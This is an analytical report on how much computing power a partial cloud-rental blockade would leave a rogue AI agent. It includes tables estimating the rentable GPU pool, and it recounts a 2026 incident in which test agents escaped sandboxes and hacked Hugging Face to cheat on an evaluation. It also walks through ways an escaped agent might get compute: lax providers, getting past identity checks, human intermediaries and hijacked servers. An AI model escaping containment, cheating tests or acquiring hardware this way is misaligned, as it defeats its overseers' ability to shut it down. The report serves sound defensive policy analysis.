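# How much computing power a partial blockade leaves, and how much a rogue AI needs

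## What a compute blockade is and why a partial one is disputed

A compute blockade is a coordinated refusal by cloud companies and other hardware rental firms to serve a rogue AI agent, meaning an AI system that answers to no human and runs on computers its developer does not control. Current AI models need hardware to run, and the machines that run them at a useful speed are expensive. Most of these machines sit in data centres, whose owners can choose their customers. Any real blockade would probably be partial, because some providers would refuse to join and others would join but enforce it badly. People who have thought about the problem disagree over whether these gaps would matter.

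### The hardware

An accelerator, or GPU, is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce each fragment of text, a computer multiplies its inputs by billions of these numbers. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does comparatively few.

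Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts count them in units of one common model, the Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is one H100's peak rate of 8-bit operations, about two thousand trillion per second. The older A100 peaks at a little under a third of that rate, so a hundred A100s equal about thirty H100e. The unit measures only arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, which determines whether a model fits on a chip, and the connections between chips, which determine whether several can work as one.

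Those connections are why accelerators are grouped into nodes. A node is one server, usually with eight accelerators joined by fast links. A standard H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a node of eight has 640. A model too big for one accelerator can run as a single copy with its weights spread across the node. A copy is one running instance of the model, together with the software that lets it act. Depending on the model, a copy may need anything from one accelerator to several nodes.

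Inference is running a finished model, and training is making or improving one. During inference the weights stay fixed and copies of the model don't need to exchange data, so a thousand copies can run in a thousand different places. During training the accelerators process a lot of data, adjusting the weights after each batch and sharing the adjustment before starting the next. This is why developers normally pack them close together and keep them running for weeks or months. Leftover nodes scattered across a dozen countries might therefore work quite well for inference but badly for training.

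### Breakout and full escape

While a model runs on hardware that its developer controls, the developer pays for the computing and can shut the model down. To run outside the developer's control, an agent needs a copy of its weights on an outside machine with enough accelerator memory. Somebody, or the agent itself, also has to install the inference software. The agent can then keep running only if the hardware is paid for or nobody notices the agent using it. Full escape means that all these steps are complete and the model's weights are running on outside hardware.

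The incident that brought rogue agents into the news in 2026 stopped well short of this. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that run a model's commands and, in this case, were meant to keep it off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around that isolation to look for answers to their tasks and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its longer technical report, OpenAI traces the intrusion, which it dates to July 11–13, to internet access that agents gained on July 8. It also finds that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers.

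The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that investigated independently, counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

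*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported in Fortune on July 21 that the models had left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The sandbox held the computer on which an agent acted. The model that chose the actions ran elsewhere, on hardware under OpenAI's control, and stayed there while its commands reached Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI could therefore end the episode by turning the models off. According to OpenAI's technical report, by July 23 staff had reported every workload of the model family shut down and had locked away the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and inference on the main model involved, which it described as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's summary of what the agents took from Hugging Face lists credentials and private data,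 but no model weights. But on July 29 the company found one more little-used version from the same family and shut that down too.

The agents also took over a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud platform for AI, and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. This gave them access to outside computers. OpenAI lists relaying requests, fetching files and publishing results among their uses, but not running a copy of the model.

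Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, describes these differences using four types of activity, with the Hugging Face attack as the running example. Breaking into someone else's system and breaking out of containment have both happened. Full escape and insider infiltration are still hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, uses the term "rogue" more strictly and denies that any of that season's incidents, at OpenAI or elsewhere, involved a rogue AI. By the definition at the start of this section, Furze is right about the July agents, because they ran on hardware that their developer could switch off.

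The question of how much computing power a blockade leaves arises only after an AI fully escapes, when a copy outside keeps running even if the developer shuts down every copy it owns. Until then, the developer can shut the AI down. A blockade doesn't help against an AI that runs inside its developer's own data centre without the developer's safeguards, because such an AI doesn't need to rent computing power. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* treats that case as a separate threat, in which the AI might get much more computing power than it could on an outside server.

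A rogue agent could also be based on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so it would not need to steal weights first. OpenAI expects that many models from outside the company, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities behind the July incident.

### Providers as gatekeepers

Сизов (2026) notes in *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень*, a Ukrainian report on the cost of computing, that engineers have so far contained these incidents by switching models off. Agents able to copy themselves to other machines would be much harder to contain this way. The need to find and pay for hardware might still hold them back, which is why rental companies matter.

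*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made an early and thorough case for using cloud companies as gatekeepers. The paper is about regulating AI developers and mentions rogue agents only in passing. Its argument is that a fairly small number of firms control the computing power that developers need. Advanced models train and run in data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators, and few developers can afford to build these, so many rent. Governments already use other private firms as gatekeepers. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks keep records and block suspect payments.

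Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and infrastructure from theft and attack. As record keepers, they log how much compute each customer uses. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and the broad nature of their workloads. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules. A blockade needs the last role. Heim and colleagues' examples of it include disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine.

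They also argue that much of this is feasible now. A provider has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. From these it can probably tell a large training run from inference and work out how much computing power each has used, without reading the customer's code or data. It can't determine finer details, such as what data went into a training run, unless the customer gives it access.

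The argument applies only partly to rogue agents, because an agent could be a much smaller customer than those Heim and colleagues were considering. Their customers run workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so a provider can spot them from the bill alone. An agent renting one node would look much like a start-up or a university laboratory. The provider would have to recognise it some other way, such as through a strict identity check or a warning from another provider, and an agent that could recruit a human front, or pass as a human, might get past the identity check. Workload classification is also open to evasion, which Heim and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

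They also acknowledge that their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, because otherwise AI activity would migrate to the ones with laxer oversight. A rogue agent would have much less to move than a regulated company, which has to relocate its offices, contracts and staff.

### Measuring a partial blockade

To say how partial a blockade is, one needs a whole to compare it with. The rentable pool is all the accelerators that an outside customer could hire, measured in H100e. It is smaller than the world's stock of AI chips, which runs to many millions of H100e, because some companies keep their chips for their own use. Coverage is the share of the rentable pool, by computing power, that the blockade denies to the agent, and residual capacity is the rest:

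residual capacity = (1 − coverage) × rentable pool

This report uses two pool sizes as examples throughout, 500,000 H100e and 5 million H100e. Both are illustrative, because there is no census of rentable capacity. A blockade covering 90% of the pool would leave 50,000 H100e in the smaller case and 500,000 in the larger, so the percentage alone gives little indication of how much compute remains.

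Coverage is also different from membership. Five very large providers could account for more of the pool than a hundred small ones. If a provider signs the agreement but unknowingly rents accelerators to the agent, those accelerators belong in the residual.

Other customers already use much of the computing power the blockade leaves, and the agent needs money and a plausible identity to rent the rest. But it may also find hardware that was never for rent, for example by hijacking machines. The quantity that matters in the end is obtainable capacity, which is the total the agent could get from all these sources.

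### The disagreement

On one view, a few GPUs are enough, so any gap defeats the blockade. Even 99.9% coverage, which would be very hard to negotiate, would leave 500 H100e in the smaller pool, or about sixty nodes of eight H100s. An agent whose model fits on one node needs less than 2% of that, and it only has to find one provider that is careless, hostile or short of customers. Because weights are a file, the agent can also be restarted from a single surviving copy. The July incident gives this view some support. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and still took until July 20 to connect its agents with an intrusion that had begun on July 11. A small rental firm might well take longer to notice a rogue agent among its customers.

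The opposing view is that survival is a poor measure of danger. The internet already holds many criminals and self-spreading programs, and Sourbut judges the damage they do, which runs to trillions of dollars a year, to be largely manageable. One more tireless hacker would not change that. To become a much greater threat, an agent would need either a large population of copies that grows faster than defenders can remove it, or the means to train a better model than itself. Either would take far more hardware than the gaps in the blockade hold, and the largest providers, which have that much, are also the easiest to bring into an agreement. This side can also cite the July incident. The attack took hundreds of agents, and OpenAI attributes it mainly to those that used extremely large amounts of reasoning. OpenAI supplied all the computing power, whereas an escaped agent would have to find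 its own. People who run AI agents for crime already face this shortage. Сизов describes an autonomous AI hacker that spent two weeks trying and failing to steal access to Amazon's model-hosting service from the AI company Perplexity, so as to run advanced models at Perplexity's expense.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The same blockade may make it fairly easy to prevent a training run on tens of thousands of accelerators but leave it nearly impossible to prevent one copy from running on one node. They disagree about whether a few copies could grow into many. If a handful of copies can earn enough to rent more hardware and hide well enough to keep it, the small gap that let them survive is enough for them to become the large population that the second view considers out of reach. For the second view to hold, something has to stop that growth: the agent runs out of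 money, the supply outside the blockade runs out, or defenders remove copies as fast as new ones appear.

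## How much capacity a given coverage leaves

A shortage of hardware can stop a rogue agent from multiplying only if the blockade leaves little hardware to rent. For the two example pools, the residual capacity, pool × (1 − coverage), comes to this many H100e:

| Coverage | Left from a pool of 500,000 | Left from a pool of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
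| 99.9% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 99.99% | 50 | 500 |

In nodes of eight H100s, the largest of these residuals is 62,500 nodes and the smallest is six.

Each additional nine in the coverage divides the residual by ten. The larger pool is ten times the size of the smaller one, so 99.9% coverage of 5 million leaves the same residual, 5,000, as 99% coverage of 500,000. Not knowing the pool's size to within a factor of ten therefore makes the residual about as uncertain as not knowing whether coverage is 99% or 99.9%.

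Mistakes about coverage also matter more as coverage rises. If the organisers believe they have covered 50% of the pool but have covered only 49%, the residual is 2% larger than they think. If they believe they have covered 99% but have covered only 98%, it is twice as large as they think. If they believe they have covered 99.9% but one member that holds 1% of the pool never checks its customers, it is eleven times as large.

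### Estimating the pool from chip sales

Nobody publishes the size of the rentable pool, but subtracting the chips that outside customers can't rent from all the AI chips sold gives an upper limit. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public data on AI hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026) reports growth of 2.6 times in a year, which would turn the roughly 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 into about 31 million by mid-2026. But the detailed estimates of who owns and who uses the chips stop at December 2025, so the subtraction has to start from 20 million.

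Some of those chips were not running yet. If a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. CoreWeave, a large GPU rental company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it said "within weeks", which supports the shorter delay. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before any cloud company has them, so Epoch AI still considers the longer delay possible.

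Other owners keep some or all of their chips for their own use. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and has no cloud division. Google owned about 5 million, more than any other company, and says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. The other half runs Google's own research and products, including the systems that choose which content and advertisements people see.

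Large AI developers use another part of the capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, but nobody else can use the capacity they rent while their contracts last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which owns most of what it uses. The same dataset covers Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, but subtracting their chips too would count most of them twice. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own hardware and sell access to them. Epoch AI thinks this may take up to another 5% of the world's capacity.

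The table shows the subtraction under both installation delays, in millions of H100e. Meta's and Google's holdings shrink in proportion to the chips not yet installed.

| What remains after each step | One-quarter delay | Two-quarter delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20.0 | 20.0 | Chipmakers' revenue and estimated prices |
| Minus chips not yet installed | 16.0 | 12.0 | Assumed delay |
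| Minus Meta | 14.2 | 10.6 | Analysts' estimates, adjusted |
| Minus Google's internal half | 12.2 | 9.1 | Google's rough split of an estimated total |
| Minus OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 8.6 | 5.6 | Power capacity and press reports |
| Minus other hosting of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | 7.8 | 5.0 | High-end guess |

Very little of this is measured directly. The most solid input is Nvidia's accounts, which show $111.0 billion of compute revenue from February to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data explains that converting revenue into chip counts requires prices and a breakdown by chip type, and Nvidia doesn't consistently give the breakdown. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most intervals is about twice the lower end, and the group has least confidence in its figures for Amazon's own chips. OpenAI's total is also fairly solid, because the company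 disclosed its data-centre power, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The evidence on Anthropic's power capacity includes an internal memo from OpenAI, its main rival.

The ownership estimate is less certain. Nvidia reports the combined share of its data-centre revenue that comes from its largest customers, and Epoch AI has to divide that share among them. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership data, Epoch AI started from analysts' estimates that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. It raised this to about 13% for 2025, because a constant share would have implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its fast-growing investment budget on Nvidia chips. The increase is reasonable, but it rests on judgement. The installation delay is an assumption, and it affects the answer more than any other step.

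The result, 5.0 to 7.8 million H100e, is a ceiling because it leaves out several deductions for which no figures are published. Microsoft and Amazon use some of their chips for their own models and products. Google Cloud's half includes the computing behind the Gemini models that Google sells to businesses. Some of the remaining chips belong to companies such as Tesla that buy them for their own use. The size of the pool depends most on how the largest companies split their chips among renting them out, running internal AI labs and powering products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists these as the three main uses and says it is quite unclear which is the largest.

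Long contracts with customers other than the big AI developers further reduce the capacity that is left. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a ranking of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the highest-rated specialist providers had booked nearly $400 billion in future contract revenue in the seven months since the previous ranking. One can't convert this sum into H100e and subtract it, because some of it may pay for hardware not yet built and some may come from the developers already in the table. But it suggests that a large part of the specialist market is committed years ahead.

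The two example pools reflect different guesses about these missing deductions. A pool of 5 million means that outside customers can use nearly everything under the lower ceiling, or about two-thirds of what is under the higher one, while a pool of 500,000 means they can use only 6% to 10%. The actual pool at the end of 2025 was probably between the two, but the stock has grown enough since then that a pool above 5 million is now possible.

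Chips also move in and out of the pool without anyone building or scrapping them. At the end of 2025 xAI was using its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, for its own work. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. Offering the site to the public instead would have added 60% to the smaller example pool. Meta, by contrast, has signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave that take chips off the open market.

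### From the largest providers to the long tail

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch has also described the share as "about two-thirds", so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight. Meta's joining a blockade would deny the agent almost nothing, because Meta isn't a major cloud company and has little computing power to rent out. So if all five joined, 71% would be the wrong figure for coverage. The other four own about 60% of the stock, but that isn't their share of the pool either.

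The earlier figures allow a rough estimate of that share. Excluding Google and Meta from the five companies' 71% leaves Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle with about 6.9 million H100e, or 5.5 million after a one-quarter installation delay. The half of Google's capacity that serves its cloud adds 2 million, for a total of 7.5 million. If OpenAI and Anthropic rent only from these four companies, they use about 2.9 million of this, and hosting their models takes up to 0.8 million more. The remaining 3.8 million is about half of the 7.8 million ceiling.

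The four largest clouds hold a smaller share of the pool than of the stock, because their biggest customers have already taken so much of their capacity. The true share might be higher than half, because CoreWeave supplies part of OpenAI's computing and some of the capacity outside the four belongs to companies that don't rent to anyone. It might also be lower, because the estimate treats everything that Microsoft and Amazon own as rentable. Chinese companies hold part of the rest. They own just over 5% of the stock, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

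SemiAnalysis provides points further along the curve. In *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) estimated in March 2025 that the 26 providers in their first ranking made up about 90% of the GPU rental market by volume. By November 2025 the firm was rating 84 providers, which it put at 95% of the volume, and tracking 209 in total. An April 2026 update added some providers, including SK Telecom in South Korea and ByteDance's cloud division, but gave no new total, so the November count is still the latest full one.

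Together, these figures give an approximate curve. The last two columns show how large the average provider in each group would be, in H100e.

| Group of providers | Cumulative share of the pool | Average size, pool of 500,000 | Average size, pool of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest clouds | about 50% | 62,500 | 625,000 |
| Next 22 | about 90% | 9,100 | 91,000 |
| Next 58 | about 95% | 430 | 4,300 |
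| Other 125 tracked | nearly 100% | 200 | 2,000 |

The curve mixes two dates, and SemiAnalysis counts volume in GPUs, which may not match a count in H100e. The firm also did not choose providers strictly by size. But the curve is steep enough that errors of this kind would not change its overall shape. The 125 providers in the last group make up 60% of the list but hold about 5% of the capacity, so a blockade that signed up all of them and nobody else would leave about 95% of the capacity open. Signing up only the four largest clouds, 2% of the list, would close about half of it.

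The same distribution makes coverage of 99% or more hard to reach. To reach 99%, the organisers need all 84 rated providers plus firms holding four-fifths of the last 5%. If the firms in that tail were all the same size, this would mean 100 of the 125, or 184 signatures in total. Each firm in the tail would hold 0.04% of the pool, so a 99.9% blockade could miss two of them. A 99.99% blockade could miss none, because one firm would hold four times the 0.01% that can be left out. Real tails are uneven, so the organisers could reach 99% with fewer signatures by approaching the larger firms first, but a refusal from one of those firms would also leave more capacity outside the blockade.

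Probably no one could verify coverage this high. SemiAnalysis knew of 124 providers in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025. Some of the additions were new companies, but others may have existed all along. In the smaller pool, 99.99% coverage leaves six nodes of eight H100s, and a single small, unlisted company could easily own more than that. The 95% figure is also a round number. If the true share of the 84 rated providers were 94%, the tail would be a fifth larger than the table shows. Claims of 90% or 95% coverage seem checkable with data of this quality, but checking a claim of 99.9% would require a census of small providers, and no such census exists.

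Nanos and colleagues found that some providers on the list hadn't launched yet, some had sold out and had no plans to expand, and some served only government customers. Others restrict who can rent. For example, Core42, a provider in the United Arab Emirates, has compliance rules that keep anyone outside the country from renting GPUs at its sites there. Most outsiders couldn't rent capacity like this even without a blockade.

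Subletting can cause chips to be counted twice. Microsoft rents chips from smaller providers and rents them to its own customers, and online marketplaces offer machines that belong to other people. To avoid double counting, one should assign each chip to the company that decides who uses it. If Microsoft joins the blockade, the chips it sublets are covered until its lease ends. They then return to an owner that may not have joined, so coverage can fall even though no member has left.

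Signatures from small cloud companies are probably also less effective than signatures from large ones. Patel and colleagues describe a long tail of newer GPU clouds that lack even basic security certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which outside auditors issue after checking a company's procedures. A company without these certificates may have trouble screening customers, even if it is willing to join.

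### What H100-equivalents hide

Two residuals of the same size in H100e can hold very different numbers of copies. H100e doesn't account for memory, so Nvidia's H200 counts the same as an H100, although SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes for the H200 and 80 for the H100. A model that needs 1,000 gigabytes fits on a node of eight H200s but not on a node of eight H100s.

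The next table shows how many chips of a single kind would add up to 5,000 H100e, the amount left in the smaller pool at 99% coverage. The A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as 2.27 H100e, assuming its 8-bit speed is half its listed 4-bit speed.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips | Nodes of eight | Memory per node | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
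| A100 (80 GB version) | 0.32 | 15,600 | 1,950 | 640 GB | 1,250 TB |
| H100 | 1 | 5,000 | 625 | 640 GB | 400 TB |
| H200 | 1 | 5,000 | 625 | 1,128 GB | 705 TB |
| B200 | 2.27 | 2,200 | 275 | 1,440 GB | 396 TB |

The number of nodes varies by a factor of seven and the total memory by a factor of three. For a model that fits in 640 gigabytes, a residual made of A100s can hold three times as many copies as one made of H100s, although each copy would run more slowly. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules that limit arithmetic speed, is a more extreme case. It counts as only 0.15 H100e but has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100 has.

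This matters for a blockade because old chips may be concentrated among the providers it doesn't cover. Nanos and colleagues list offering nothing newer than the A100, AMD's MI250X or the RTX 3090, a gaming card, as one of the failings that place a provider below SemiAnalysis' recommended tiers. If the providers outside the agreement are mostly of this kind, their chips could have a lot of memory even if their total in H100e looks small. Epoch AI's stock excludes gaming cards because it counts only dedicated AI chips.

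Memory matters more for agents than for simple chatbots. A model stores intermediate results for all the text it is working with, and this store grows large on long tasks. SemiAnalysis reports that long agent conversations strain the memory on the accelerators and make operators move part of the store elsewhere. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that takes into account memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. H100e are therefore an increasingly poor measure of how many agents the world's chips can run.

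The unit also doesn't measure reliability, which is generally worse at lower-rated providers. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) compared a top-rated provider with a middling one. They assumed that each accelerator at the weaker provider fails once in 15,000 hours of use, and that for inference the provider takes an hour to notice and eight more to repair the node. A node of eight would then fail about every 78 days and be down less than half a percent of the time. For inference on single nodes, they found almost no difference in total cost between the two providers at equal GPU prices, and they note that inference companies already make good use of spare capacity from lower-rated providers around the world. An H100e in the tail is therefore worth nearly as much as one in a first-rate data centre to an agent that only wants to run copies. Failures disrupt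 training more. A run that used 2,000 of the weaker provider's accelerators together would have a failure every seven or eight hours, and without special software each one would stop the whole run until it could restart from its last saved state.

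## How much of the remainder an agent could get

A blockade that covers 99% of the smaller pool leaves 5,000 H100e, but a rogue agent could rent only a small part of that. It has to find a free machine, meet the provider's price, get past any identity check, fit its model into the machine's memory and keep the machine long enough to do something with it. Multiplying the 5,000 H100e by the share that meets each condition gives a rough estimate of how much the agent could rent. Nobody has measured these shares, so the ones used here are assumptions. The evidence mostly shows only whether a share is likely to be high or low.

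### Five filters

Limited availability probably rules out the most computing power. In March 2025 SemiAnalysis called GPU rental a buyers' market, with about a hundred clouds competing for mostly the same customers. By early 2026 the market had reversed, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on GPUs at both the largest clouds and the specialist ones. Listings also overstate what is free. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Hydra Host* that many of the GPUs listed on the marketplace of that name were "at capacity" when they tried it, even the A100, a chip from 2020. The worked example assumes that 15% of the residual is free at any moment, which leaves 750 H100e.

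The agent must then pay for the machines. Renting all 750 H100e would cost $45,000 a day at an assumed price of $2.50 per H100e per hour. Some providers also require a large deposit or a form of payment that the agent may not have. The example assumes that the agent can meet the price and terms for 80% of the free machines, or 600 H100e. The agent's income also limits how much it can rent. With $5,000 a day, it could rent about 83 H100e.

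Providers outside the blockade may still check identities, since a customer with a stolen card leaves them with an unpaid bill. But the company that owns a machine isn't always the one that deals with the customer. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* compares brokers to estate agents, who match owners with customers and talk to both. Aggregators work more like Amazon's marketplace, where owners list their machines and customers choose for themselves. An owner who rents out machines through an aggregator depends on the aggregator's checks. The customer may not know much about the owner either. For example, Hydra Host's listings often didn't show which provider a machine belonged to. The example assumes that the agent gets past the identity check, or meets none, for half of the machines, which leaves 300 H100e.

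The model must also fit on the available machines. The model in this example needs one whole node with 640 gigabytes of memory, so the agent can't use accelerators offered individually or nodes with less memory. If 80% of the machines qualify, 240 H100e remain.

Finally, the agent has to replace machines when their rentals end. If a rental lasts L days on average and takes s days to replace, the agent has a machine for L / (L + s) of the time. Copying the 640 gigabytes of weights takes about eleven minutes at one gigabyte a second, but finding another affordable provider with machines available and not too careful about its customers would take longer. With two-day rentals and one day to replace each, the agent has two-thirds of the 240 H100e on average, or 160.

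Longer contracts would solve that problem but raise others. Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, an article on the 2024 fall in rental prices, says that older providers had pushed customers to commit to three to five years, at $4 or more an hour per GPU. Three years of one node at $4 per GPU comes to about $840,000, and a provider would want a customer it could identify and sue if the payments stopped. By August 2024, according to Latent Space, customers willing to bid for a few days or weeks could find H100s for $1 to $2 an hour.

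The table shows the worked example between a strict case and a loose one. The percentages in all three cases are assumptions. Rentals last six hours in the strict case and thirty days in the loose case, with one day to find a replacement in both.

| Filter | Strict | Worked example | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual capacity (H100e) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The machine is free | 5%: 250 | 15%: 750 | 30%: 1,500 |
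| The agent can meet the price and terms | 60%: 150 | 80%: 600 | 90%: 1,350 |
| The agent passes or avoids an identity check | 20%: 30 | 50%: 300 | 80%: 1,080 |
| The model fits | 50%: 15 | 80%: 240 | 90%: 972 |
| The rental lasts | 20%: 3 | 67%: 160 | 97%: 941 |

In the worked example, the agent gets 3.2% of the remainder, or 20 nodes of eight H100s each, for about $9,600 a day ($3.5 million a year). It gets less than one complete node in the strict case and more than a hundred in the loose case. These two results differ by a factor of about 300, although no single assumption differs between them by more than a factor of six.

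Multiplying the shares also assumes that the filters are independent, and they probably aren't. A provider that rents by the hour to anyone with a working card is lax about both identity and payment, so a machine that passes one of these filters is more likely to pass the other. This would make 160 too low. But some machines may be idle because they are old, unreliable or short of memory. Idle machines would then be less likely than average to fit the model, which would make 160 too high.

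The 3.2% is also unlikely to hold for much larger residuals. An agent that got 3.2% of 50,000 H100e would have 1,600, costing $96,000 a day, and its income might then be a tighter limit than the supply. For a residual of 500, 3.2% is 16 H100e, or two nodes. An average is not very informative at that size, because the outcome depends on whether one or two particular companies have a free machine and don't look closely at who is renting it.

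### How price cuts both ways

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year, and considered demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. SemiAnalysis' index of one-year H100 rentals showed a 40% rise. An agent that could afford to rent 160 H100e before a 30% rise could afford only 123 afterward on the same budget. A provider with a waiting list can also turn away a customer that looks odd without losing revenue.

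In a glut, by contrast, a company with empty machines and loans to repay has a strong reason not to ask customers many questions. Latent Space calculated in 2024 that a company buying new H100s would lose money over five years if the rental price fell below $1.65 an hour, and some short rentals were already going for less. The shortage of 2026 therefore helps a blockade, but its organisers can't count on the shortage lasting, since prices have already fallen sharply once.

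However, the agent may still be able to get a machine that another customer is renting. If it offers more than the going rate, the owner can accept its offer when the current rental ends. A partial blockade makes this easier, because the customer who loses the machine can move to a provider inside the agreement and the agent can't. Over time, legitimate customers could move to providers inside the agreement while the agent took up the capacity of those outside it.

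If the agent could outbid every other customer in the residual, the availability filter would no longer apply, and the other four filters would leave about 1,070 H100e. If outbidding them took a price 50% above the assumed $2.50, the agent would pay about $96,000 a day. That is ten times the cost of the worked example for nearly seven times the capacity. The agent would also have to wait years for machines on long contracts, and a new customer that outbids everyone at several small providers may attract attention.

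It is doubtful that an agent could keep paying such prices. In 2024 a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong argued that companies would run similar agents legally, for profit, and that their competition would push down the price of AI work, or push up the price of computing, until the two were about equal. An agent that had to hide would then struggle to earn enough from honest work to rent computing power. The argument is weaker for an agent that steals, because it could pay more than any business could justify until the stolen money ran out.

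### Sources that a rental blockade does not touch

An agent can also buy gaming cards from shops or data-centre accelerators from dealers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the H100's launch price as $34,000, so eight would have cost $272,000, excluding the server. Renting eight at $2.50 an hour each costs $480 a day, so the purchase price equals about nineteen months' rent. An agent that can rent has little reason to spend so much at once. For one that can't, buying is an expensive fallback, although it ends the problem of rentals running out.

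An agent that buys hardware needs somewhere to put it and someone to install it. Epoch AI estimates that one AI chip draws around 1,000 watts under full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The eight accelerators in a node therefore draw about 8 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings can supply. Twenty nodes would draw 160 kilowatts, which requires a proper electrical installation and produces a lot of heat. An agent could therefore run a few copies of itself on purchased hardware quite discreetly, but a large population would need premises that are much easier to find.

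The agent could also act through an intermediary, a person or company that rents or buys computing power on its behalf, perhaps without knowing for whom. This weakens the blockade at the covered providers as well as the others, because the contract is with a real customer who has a real bank account. But intermediaries want to be paid, they may cheat the agent, and any one of them could go to the police.

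The blockade doesn't stop an agent from using hijacked servers, because an intruder doesn't ask the owner for service. Security at many specialist GPU clouds seems to be poor. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers used known techniques and found simple weaknesses, some of which had been public knowledge for more than three years. At one provider, the weaknesses together allowed one customer to run programs on another customer's machines, which the testers showed using two of their own accounts. The providers have since fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they were doing so. But these 25 providers are a small part of the market, and all had agreed to let outsiders test them.

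The computing power an agent could get by hijacking is harder to estimate. Most computers on the internet have no accelerator and would run a large model too slowly to be useful, if at all. An agent good at hacking would face this limit even if it could take over more than 90% of the internet, as one participant in the 2024 discussion suggested. The accelerators worth taking are expensive, and in a shortage most of them have a paying user who would notice if the work slowed down. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion within days. An agent relying on hijacked machines would therefore probably lose them quickly and constantly need new ones.

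Even a complete rental blockade would leave all of these sources open, so the capacity an agent could obtain never falls quite to zero. In the strict case above, where the agent can't rent a single node, it might depend on them entirely to keep running.

### The 2024 argument over locking down GPUs

Much of this disagreement appeared in May and June 2024, in the comments on Segerie's forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024). Segerie argued that AI systems that could copy themselves, fund themselves and adapt to avoid shutdown deserved more attention. In Segerie's account, one of the main variables is whether an AI can pay for cloud GPUs. If a GPU costs a dollar an hour and the AI can reliably earn a dollar an hour with it, the number of copies can grow until something else limits it.

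A sceptical commenter replied that such agents would live at the fringes of society, under constant pursuit and with far less computing power than the leading AI companies. The commenter thought that crime would be hard to prevent but that paying for compute would be "relatively easy to stop". Another participant doubted this, because restricting access to legitimate compute would mean preventing people from buying or renting ordinary servers with eight H100s, which seemed quite difficult.

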